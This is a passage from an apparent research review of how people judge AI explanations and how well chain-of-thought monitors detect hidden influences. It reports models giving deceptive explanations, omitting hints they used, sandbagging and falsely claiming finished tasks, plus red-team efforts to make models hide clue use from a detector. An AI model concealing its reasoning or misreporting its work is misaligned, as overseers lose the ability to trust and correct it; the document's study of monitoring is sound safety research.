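The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and their AUC was higher, than with the default explanations. This suggests that the default text caused much of the readers' error, since a similar group of readers did better when the wording matched the model's confidence. But the improvement comes from selecting data after the fact, and nobody tested it on new readers.

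The matched wording also didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. They were better at telling when to doubt the model, but they seldom had a better answer of their own. Outside an experiment, an overseer who doubts an answer can look for another source.

### Reasons for a false claim

The readers in these experiments saw explanations of honest mistakes. Danry and colleagues tested what happens when the text argues for a conclusion someone else has chosen, using their pairs of honest and deceptive explanations from GPT-3 in a preregistered experiment. They report 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, though their subtotals (589 people who judged news headlines and 610 who judged trivia) add up to 1,199. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the headlines.

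Each participant rated 20 statements from 1, "definitely false", to 5, "definitely true". After each rating, the participant saw feedback from an AI system and could revise the rating. Half the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the other half saw the label followed by a reason. About half of the feedback each person received was deceptive, meaning it supported the wrong verdict.

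The coefficients in the regression tables of Danry and colleagues imply the following average ratings after the feedback.

| Statement and AI label | Headlines, label only | Headlines, label and reason | Trivia, label only | Trivia, label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| True, labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| False, labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
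| False, labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 | 3.48 | 3.47 |

For headlines, a deceptive reason moved the average rating a further 0.25 points in the wrong direction, whether the headline was true or false. An honest reason moved it 0.15 points in the right direction for true headlines and 0.07 for false ones. These shifts are modest on a five-point scale, but adding deceptive reasons to deceptive labels was enough to make participants believe false headlines more than true ones. With the deceptive labels alone, they still believed the true headlines slightly more.

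The published paper reports larger figures for the deceptive reasons, 0.32 and −0.72. Those are interaction terms, which compare a reason's effect in one condition with its effect in another, so they are larger than the actual change in the ratings.

For trivia, deceptive reasons had no significant effect beyond that of the label. The label alone already had a large effect, with people rating false trivia 2.29 when the AI called it false and 3.48 when the AI called it true.

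Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. For true headlines, participants revised their ratings by 0.94 points on average after a deceptive explanation and by 0.54 after an honest one. For false headlines, the figures were 0.68 and 0.39. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may persuade for the same reasons that false news spreads, such as novelty and emotional content.

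Deceptive explanations may have led to larger revisions simply because honest ones had less room to change ratings. The figures imply that before reading an honest explanation, participants already rated true headlines at 3.2 or more on average and false ones at 2.0 or less. Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can lower that rating by only one point but raise it by three. So the larger revisions don't show that the deceptive text was better written or better argued.

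### What "it convinced me" was worth

For an overseer, the ratio between the average revisions after honest and deceptive explanations matters more than the cause of the difference. The experiment gives average revisions, not how often people changed their minds. But if the two were proportional, an honest explanation was only about 0.57 times as likely as a deceptive one to change a reader's mind, for both true and false headlines. A reader who initially thought an explanation equally likely to be honest or deceptive should then have lowered her probability that it was honest to about 36% after it changed her mind.

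This ratio of 0.57 depends on participants having been mostly right to begin with. When a person's first opinion is usually correct, an explanation that overturns it is more likely to be a bad one. The ratio doesn't apply to an overseer who consults an AI system because she has no idea of the answer.

The AI's labels were wrong about half the time for true and false headlines alike, so a label had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and someone who knew this should have ignored it. Participants didn't know, since Danry and colleagues told them only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive. The experiment therefore measured how much people trust an AI fact-checker they have never used, and that trust would have been reasonable if most such systems were honest and accurate.

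Participants who trusted AI more were more easily misled by labels given without reasons, but adding reasons didn't significantly widen the gap between them and less trusting participants. A test of whether people stop to question their first answer didn't predict who would resist being misled. Those who claimed to know more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive reason for it. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may reflect overconfidence.

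Length also had a different effect here, as Danry and colleagues found that longer deceptive explanations of true headlines persuaded people less. Each extra word went with a rating about 0.03 points higher for the headline. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it's weaker evidence than the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, who controlled the length. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that more text always makes people more credulous.

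### Bad logic as a warning sign

Danry and colleagues call some of the deceptive explanations logically invalid, because they could be true while the verdict was false. For example, GPT-3 supported the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize by saying that he had been honored for his research on HIV, which wouldn't show that he had won that prize. GPT-3 also rejected a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland, stating that he had never visited troops there. That explanation is untrue but logically valid, because the verdict would follow if it were true.

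When the headline was false, deceptive explanations persuaded people less if their logic was invalid (regression coefficient −0.35 points, p = 0.02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines. The researchers conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them against deception.

Checking an explanation's logic would protect readers only if deceptive explanations were invalid more often than honest ones. In this experiment they weren't, because the researchers had balanced the set. They classified 14 of the 28 deceptive explanations of headlines as invalid, and 14 of the 28 honest ones, so invalid logic had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for deception. A system can also make a deceptive argument valid by inventing a premise, as GPT-3 did about the troops, and readers who check only the logic won't catch that.

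(An "honest" explanation in this experiment was one that supported the right verdict, and its details could still be wrong. One of them calls Jens Stoltenberg NATO's deputy secretary-general, when he was its secretary-general.)

### Explanations that readers can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the results were disappointing because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. For example, a reader given the factors of 8,633 can verify that it isn't prime, but a reader given a paragraph of plausible reasons about an unfamiliar news story can't verify anything unless she can look up the facts.

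Later results mostly fit the idea that explanations help when readers can verify them. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped people with logic questions, where the whole argument was on the page, but not with visual puzzles. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, most participants lacked the knowledge to check what they read, and their judgments were barely better than chance. But none of these experiments varied verifiability on its own, so other differences between the tasks could explain the results.

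The word "only" in Fok and Weld's hypothesis looks too strong. "I am not sure" doesn't let anyone verify an answer, yet readers were better at judging answers when the model's wording matched its internal confidence. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the matched wording didn't improve people's own answers, and that Fok and Weld were trying to explain that kind of improvement.

In *Show me the evidence*, published in January 2026, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues described an experiment in which readers could do their own checking. They recruited 208 non-experts to judge an AI fact-checker built on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict, its percentage certainty and two documents it had relied on, which they could open with a click in the same window. They then had up to five minutes to choose between using the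 verdict and doing more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, with quotes from the documents. For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, the AI quoted a passage saying that a windmill on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader could open the document and find the passage. Another group saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as conflicts between the documents. The rest saw only the verdict and the AI's level of certainty restated.

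| Text shown with the verdict | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 73% | 36% | 2.1 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 1.9 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 2.2 |

The explanations didn't significantly change how often people relied on wrong verdicts. In every group, participants were about twice as likely to use a correct verdict as a wrong one. If an overseer was 80% sure that a verdict was correct and learned that one of these participants would use it, she could raise her confidence to about 89%. If she learned that the participant wouldn't use it, she should lower her confidence to about 62%.

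These readers did better than the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, since sorting answers at these rates would give an AUC of about 0.69. It is unclear whether the documents explain the difference, because the tasks, questions and AI systems also differed. Warren and colleagues gave every group the documents, so nobody knows how their participants would have done without them.

The experiment was also too small to show that explanations are harmless. Participants accepted wrong verdicts about 4 percentage points more often when the AI gave reasons than when it gave a restatement. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the true difference between 4 points lower and 12 points higher. All the participants judged the same eight claims, and the AI was wrong about four of them, so the result also depends on how easy those four mistakes were to spot.

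### Whether people do check

An explanation that can be checked is of little use if the reader doesn't check it. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues cite, participants followed a link to a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own fact-checking study, where the documents were one click away in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The design of the screen may therefore matter as much as the content of the explanation. The researchers also suggest that fact-checking may have seemed more important to participants than answering ordinary questions.

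Written reasons partly replaced checking the documents. Among participants who saw only a restatement, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw reasons. This didn't measurably harm their decisions, but the conditions were favorable. The documents were short, the explanations quoted them, and the researchers had edited the explanations to make sure they worked as intended. If the documents were longer and the system chose quotations to mislead, skipping the check could harm readers' decisions more. Warren and colleagues warn about selective quotation.

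Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to what the text contributed. They rated an explanation as more useful when the AI was right (5.3 on a seven-point scale) than when it was wrong (4.6). Participants who saw only the restatement, which contained no reasons, gave a similar pattern of ratings (5.2 and 4.2). They had probably decided from the documents whether the verdict was right, and then given the text some of the credit.

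The percentage certainty also affected people. They used 63% of the verdicts that the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty. The researchers had balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the AI's certainty was no guide to which verdicts were right. As with "I am sure", readers treated a statement of confidence as evidence before they had any record of how often such statements were correct.

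### Judging reliance by results or by strategy

In these experiments, following a wrong answer from the AI counts as a failure. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They distinguish it from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the AI was a sensible policy given what the person could know.

The difference between judging reliance by its outcomes and judging it as a strategy matters when the reader knows less than the system. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions, so they would have done slightly better by never overruling it. Always following the AI would have meant accepting all its errors, but it was still the best strategy available to most participants.

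People who often rely on wrong answers may be gullible, or they may have had a fairly good source, no way to check it and nothing better to use. An explanation harms them if it makes them more confident than the source's record justifies, because they may then stop looking for better evidence or take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

### Limits of the experiments

Most of the participants were lay people doing short online tasks. Steyvers, Danry, Warren and their colleagues did not recruit experts as a group, and people's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute. An expert could do better because she can check claims that a lay reader has to trust. She could also do worse than she expects if she has learned to recognize human mistakes and an AI system makes different ones, as the mathematicians of First Proof found. Warren and colleagues call for tests with domain experts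 for this reason.

Participants also spent little time with each system. Those in Warren and colleagues' experiment spent about half an hour on eight claims, and those in Danry and colleagues' experiment judged 20 statements. An overseer who uses the same system for months can find out which answers were wrong and learn what the explanations for them looked like. Short experiments show how people respond before they have had the chance to learn this.

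Danry and colleagues tested a limited kind of deception. They told GPT-3 which conclusion to defend and selected explanations for relevance and low repetition. The model didn't choose when to deceive, and it couldn't adapt to a skeptical reader or protect a reputation for honesty by telling the truth on easy questions. A system that could do these things might be considerably more persuasive. However, about half the feedback in the experiment was deceptive. A strategic deceiver would probably lie rarely, because readers who could later check the feedback would soon stop trusting a source that lied so often.

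GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are also several generations behind current systems, and the 2026 experiment used a small model that the researchers could run themselves. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which raises the overseer's starting belief in an answer. The likelihood ratio could be lower than in these experiments if newer models defend their remaining mistakes more skillfully, or higher if they admit doubt when they have reason to.

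These experiments also tested only whether explanations helped or misled readers about the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's usefulness to people from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the way the model reached its answer.

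## Experiments on whether models' explanations reveal what they did

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody can yet read a language model's internal computation as a list of reasons. The most common workaround is to put a reason to choose a particular answer in the question, then check whether the model's explanation mentions using it.

### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for chains of thought in 2023. An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. She asks again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model still answers B, she excludes the question. If it switches to D, she reads its chain of thought. The chain of thought passes the test if it mentions the professor and fails if it doesn't.

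Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the test on three small open models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, a line of metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking the suggested option. At least 80% of the chains of thought failed the test in every combination of model, hint and question set. Nearly all failed when the hint was the metadata or the black squares.

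Larger models trained to reason have the same weakness. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often leave out hints they have used, and that how often they do so depends on the hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites Anthropic's figures for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). The chain of thought acknowledged the hint 60% of the time when it was an expert's opinion, but never when it was grading code that gave away the answer. METR found that small changes in how a hint appears can alter these rates.

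How often models disclose the hints that sway them determines how much an overseer can learn when an explanation doesn't mention a hint. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that a hint swayed the model, and that a model which ignored the hint wouldn't mention it. If models disclose such hints 60% of the time, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and should lower her estimate to 29%. If they never disclose them, her estimate should stay at 50%.

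The test can also mark an accurate chain of thought as unfaithful. In Anthropic's version, the hint gave the right answer to a question the model had previously got wrong, and a right answer on the second try counted as use of the hint. But a model can also get the second try right by a lucky guess, and then it has no use of the hint to disclose. When METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 multiple-choice questions twice without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time.

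### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test doesn't distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. A chain of thought condenses a very large computation, much of it parallel, into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. If a model relied on both the professor and its own knowledge of chemistry, a chain that covers only the chemistry is incomplete, but it is unfaithful only if the chemistry played no part.

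They looked for signs that the failed chains had affected the answers. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. For chains that had left out the professor, the answer changed 20% to 40% of the time in one model and generally less than 20% in the other two. In another test, they made a model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. In one model, at least half of the chains they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

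These tests show that some of the text affected the answer, but not that the text was true. A model could write a bad argument for the professor's answer and then depend on that argument, and the chain would pass both tests. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) also test reasoning models and conclude only that failing to mention the hint doesn't by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

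Zaman and Srivastava's third argument uses repeated sampling. They had each model answer the same hinted question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the hint. They reason that this chance should rise with k if the chains that omit the hint are merely incomplete, and stay flat if they are unfaithful. For the professor's hint, the chance reached almost 90% with sixteen chains in one model but stayed below 50% in the other two. It barely rose for the metadata and black-square hints.

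A rising curve is weaker evidence than that. If a model mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its chains, it would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen chains. The curve would rise in the same way even if the other 87% were fabrications. The result is still useful in practice, because an overseer who can ask sixteen times may learn about an influence that a single chain would probably not mention.

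An explanation that leaves out the professor can be as unhelpful as a false one to an overseer who wants to know whether he swayed the model. But a chain of thought that never mentions a hint may still show in some other way that the model used it.

### Clues that take work to use

METR tried to measure how often that happens. Its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, so that a model was very unlikely to guess correctly, and kept only the problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. They then gave the model a clue to the answer. If it answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue.

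METR's researchers also made many of the clues harder than the original hints, which stated the answer outright. Some of their 131 clues had to be worked out. In one, a programmer's note gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To test whether a clue needed written reasoning, the researchers asked the model to solve it without a chain of thought. They counted the clue as requiring reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time.

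METR judged the chains by two standards. The strict standard, the same as in the hint test, required the model to acknowledge the clue in its chain. The relaxed standard also accepted a chain that showed every major step of working out the clue, whatever the model claimed to be doing. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it multiplied 8 by 2 in a dream, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. This chain fails the strict standard because the model lies about where the numbers came from, but it passes the relaxed one because a reader can follow the calculation.

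The models were unreliable even on complex clues by the strict standard, but they hardly ever failed by the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three plausible failures, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they had mislabeled those three. The number of runs makes the evidence look broader than it is, because the runs repeated about 55 such clues, many of them similar, across three models, six prompts and about a hundred problems.

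The likely reason is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text, in what researchers call a forward pass. One of METR's clues was the calculation 123 × 456 + 789 − 49,956. The model couldn't reliably do it in one pass, so it wrote down 56,088, then 56,877, then 6,921, needing each written number to get the next. If it had left out these steps to hide its use of the clue, it would usually have got the answer wrong.

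This resembles a costly signal, except that the disadvantage comes from leaving something out. Training can change a sentence such as "I relied on the precedents" without making the answers worse, because the model doesn't need that sentence to reach them, but steps that the model does need are harder to change.

### What a detector's verdict is worth

METR also tested whether an overseer who didn't know about the clue could tell that a model had used it. METR used OpenAI's o3 as the overseer and gave it the mathematics problem and the other model's output, including its reasoning, but not the clue. For comparison, METR added runs in which a model had solved easier problems without any clue. The overseer flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the runs in which it didn't.

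A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 99.3 ÷ 3.8, or about 26. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 96.2, or about 1/137. If an overseer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model used a clue, a flag should raise her estimate to about 21%, and no flag should lower it to less than 1 in 10,000.

Even with a detector this accurate, about four in five flags would be false alarms if 1% of runs involved the behavior. If only 100 runs in a million involved it, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 38,000 runs without the behavior. METR thinks error rates like these are acceptable for some uses, such as catching deliberately insecure code, but not for making sure that a model never breaks into an important system.

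A flag's strength as evidence depends mostly on how often innocent text triggers the detector. On the runs METR used to develop the detector, the false alarm rate was 0.05%, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 2,000 and would have raised a 1% prior to 95%. On new runs the ratio fell to 26, although the detector caught almost as many of the real cases. Twelve of its 32 false alarms came from a single prompt telling the model to think like a caveman while solving the problem. An overseer who knows a detector's false alarm rate only from the examples used to tune it could badly overrate its flags.

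The detector also caught about 99% of the runs with the easiest clues, which the models could use without any reasoning and often didn't mention. When a chain of thought hides a clue, the steps leading to the correct answer may be missing. If a page of unsuccessful mathematics is followed by the answer 1,097 with no derivation, that gap suggests that the number came from somewhere else. An overseer can therefore learn from an unfaithful explanation by checking whether its reasoning leads to the answer.

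Looking for gaps in a model's explanation works less well if the model could have produced a convincing derivation. METR's problems were too hard for that. But the model in the earlier lawyer example can easily write a good argument from precedent whether or not the lawyer's opinion swayed it, so an overseer would find no gap in its text.

### Needed for the answer or for the influence

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reached a conclusion similar to METR's, working with Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the Google experiment on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026). They gave each model 60 science questions it could answer correctly, with either a simple hint that stated a wrong answer or a complex hint from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer.

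They measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. For simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 percentage points in two open models to 38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and 5 points in GPT-5.5. The highest was 17 points in Qwen3.5-122B, though that model received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but nearly always disclosed them.

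The drop may occur because a model can't use a complex hint silently, or because it is less inclined to follow a hint once it has to work it out in the open. Dhoot and colleagues point out that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either would help an overseer who wants to catch hidden influence.

They also found that a task can require written reasoning in one model but not in another. They measured how much better each model did with a chain of thought than without one. When multiplying large numbers, most models improved a great deal. GPT-5.5 improved by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8 improved by at most 12. An overseer therefore can't assume that a step one model had to write down will appear in the reasoning of a more capable successor.

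Models also often wrote out the working for hints they could have decoded silently. This is encouraging, but nothing forced them to do it, so Dhoot and colleagues warn that models might stop if training penalizes such disclosures.

A second study from the same month, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, shows that a model's reasoning can hide an influence on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on diagnosis and other prediction tasks that were very difficult for them. They counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one. They then removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

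Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of every 50 right answers, or 20%, depended on that fact, and an informative chain of thought should name it as an influence at least that often. In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers that needed a chain of thought, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never named either fact as an influence. The absence of any mention of sex as an influence would therefore have given an overseer almost no evidence about whether it had affected the answer.

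Bürger and colleagues reconcile this with the results on complex hints. A model may need to write several lines to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass. The model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, but the age can influence that answer without appearing in the reasoning. With METR's hard clues, by contrast, the model had to write in order to use the clue. Bürger and colleagues still expect reasoning to reveal an influence when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it.

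To judge whether she would see a bias in the written reasoning, an overseer should therefore ask how much work the bias itself would take, because the difficulty of the task is a poor guide. METR suggests that considering an applicant's race when reviewing a résumé, or agreeing with a user out of flattery, takes very little work. Planning a sabotage that nobody will notice probably takes a lot.

### Predicting the model's other answers

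Hint tests check whether an explanation mentions one known influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* based its broader test on predicting a model's answers to related questions and applied it to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, predicts whether he has heart disease, and explains its prediction. A second model, the predictor, reads the description and the first model's answer, then guesses how the first model will answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects, perhaps age and cholesterol. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is its accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

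A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 30%. A value of 100% would mean that explanations made the model fully predictable, and a negative value would mean that they made predictions less accurate.

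The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictor models. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% after normalization. Some of the behavior that the predictors still missed was unpredictable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would have scored 91% for Gemma 3 27B and 78% for Qwen3-32B, compared with the actual scores of 35% and 36%.

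The normalized gain from explanations varied widely by task, from 6% for moral dilemmas about who should die in a car accident to 43% for diabetes diagnoses. The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the related case wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, with rates of about 15% for the smallest model and about 7% for the frontier models.

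GPT-5.2 gave one of the highly misleading explanations in a dilemma where a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. A model that followed this principle would have continued again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which would kill the four men.

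In the first version of the dilemma, a rule of never intervening and a rule of sparing women lead to the same choice, so that choice doesn't help tell them apart. In the second version, they lead to different choices. If a model following either rule would make the choice it implies 95% of the time, the swerve favors the rule of sparing women by 19 to 1. This one extra answer gives the overseer much better evidence than the stated principle did. She shouldn't conclude from one pair of questions that the model generally favors women, since something else may have affected this choice, but she can conclude that the stated principle probably didn't decide it. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

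The broader results don't support the conclusion this pair might suggest, that models mislead mainly about biases they have been trained to avoid showing. When a model predicted people's incomes, a highly misleading explanation was more likely if the two cases differed in education, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. In the moral dilemmas, differences in social values raised the risk only slightly. The researchers think the main problem is that models have difficulty putting their criteria into words.

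### What a model knows about itself

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything specific to the model that gave it. A sensible account of why someone would diagnose heart disease could help predict the diagnosis for the next patient, no matter who wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

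| Model family | Normalized gain, model's own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding.)

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more informative than an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about its own decisions that an outsider can't get from the question and the model's answer. The Gemma 3 models had this advantage even though they don't write a chain of thought, so summarizing earlier reasoning can't fully account for it.

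The table also shows that this advantage is small, since the outside explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. So if a self-explanation helps an overseer predict what a model will do next, it probably helps mostly because it is a reasonable argument for the answer, and only a little because it comes from the model that gave the answer.

The predictors in this study were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested people as well. Hong and Roth told participants that a "robot", which was GPT-4, had answered a yes-or-no general knowledge question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation on the question. The study used 50 original questions with seven variations each. Participants first predicted without GPT-4's explanation and later with it.

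The explanations made predictions more accurate, both for people and for the two language models that served as judges in the same study. The weaker judge improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15, largely because the stronger judge already did better without explanations. These gains aren't comparable with the much smaller ones in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The judges could decline to guess, so part of their improvement may come from declining less often. An explanation of a factual answer may also state facts that answer the next question, which would help the reader without revealing anything about how the model decides.

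Hong and Roth also compared explanations written after the answer with chains of thought written before it. The judges gained slightly more from the later explanations, even though only a chain of thought could have helped cause the answer. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers varied the questions, so a single figure for how much explanations help reflects the test as much as the model.

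### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

OpenAI's researchers have largely stopped trying to measure faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they argue that it is too strict a standard and too hard to measure. Their example is a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought leaves out part of its computation, but anyone who knows that fact can still follow it. They measure monitorability instead, which depends on the reader as well as the text, since a monitor that can't read French can't use a faithful explanation written in French.

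Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test, each with its own way of establishing what the model did:

- In an **intervention** test, they change the question, for example by adding a patient's own guess at a diagnosis, and ask a monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a **process** test, they choose problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways, and check whether the monitor can find one of those ways in the reasoning behind a right answer.
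- In an **outcome** test, they use a task whose result shows what the model did. If a program passes tests that no honest program could pass, the model must have cheated.

Their score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and METR's detector would score about 0.96. Like a likelihood ratio, the score doesn't depend on how common the behavior is, so researchers can compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

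An overseer can't work out a likelihood ratio from the score alone, because three monitors with a score of 0.81 could give her very different evidence.

| Real cases caught | Innocent cases cleared | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag | Belief after a flag, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 99% | 82 | 1/5 | 45% |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 1/9 | 8% |
| 99% | 82% | 5 | 1/82 | 5% |

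The monitor in the first row suits an overseer who plans to act on flags, and the monitor in the last row suits one who plans to rely on the absence of a flag. To choose between them, an overseer needs both error rates, not just their product.

The process tests measure how often the monitor recognizes a method that the model used, but not how often it would report that method when the model didn't use it. Measuring the second rate would require clear cases in which the monitor ought to find nothing. Guan and colleagues have none, because a model that gets a problem wrong may have used the right method and made an arithmetic mistake. They therefore set the share of such cases that the monitor judges correctly to 100%.

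Intervention tests need a different correction. Suppose a model without a hint guesses a certain option 25% of the time. When a hint points to that option, the model follows it 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the option 85% of the time. The hint decided 80 of every 85 of those picks. But an experimenter who sees only the totals can be sure only that the hint decided at least 60, the excess over the guessing rate, and she can't tell which 60. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor a perfect detection score if it flags at least 60 of the 85. That is fair to the monitor, but one that flagged exactly 60 would have missed at least a quarter of the answers that the hint decided. An overseer who took the score to mean that the monitor caught every case would treat the absence of a flag as proof that the hint had no influence, when the likelihood ratio of that evidence was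 no stronger than about 1/4.

By these measures, Guan and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought generally made a model easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answer. In many tests, detection also improved when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in reply.

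Random variation can look like concealment in these tests. During one training run, the score for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) seemed to fall. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being marked down for not finding a motive behind ordinary mistakes. They now use one set of runs to decide whether an intervention had an effect and a separate set to score the monitor.

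### From planted hints to misconduct

Planted hints and clues stand in for behavior that an overseer would worry about, and METR describes clue use as a strained substitute for dangerous behavior. METR told the models to use the clues because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, and a model that follows instructions has no reason to hide what it is doing. The runs that used clues and the runs that didn't also came from different kinds of prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart than runs in ordinary use would be.

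The stand-ins are also hard to avoid. Researchers have to know what the model did to score a detector, and METR notes that when they can find that out easily, they have less need to read the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's outcome tests come closer to real misconduct. In most of them, the monitor caught nearly every case, and its main fault was false alarms. The exception was a set of tasks that the model couldn't complete because a tool or vital information was missing. Some models claimed to have done the task anyway, and their reasoning contained no sign of the lie for the monitor to detect. Guan and colleagues think this kind of lie falls outside the conditions in which chains of thought are reliable, because a model needs no written reasoning to claim that it has finished.

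For METR's study, expert prompters from the security company Gray Swan spent 119 hours trying to get models to use clues without revealing it in their reasoning. They had models reason like cavemen, encode their thoughts, or imagine that they were keeping secrets from Nazis. None of these attempts defeated the detector, partly because the resulting text was noticeably strange. But training may make a model much better at concealment than an outsider's instructions do, and METR warns that its results don't show that these models are incapable of hiding their reasoning.

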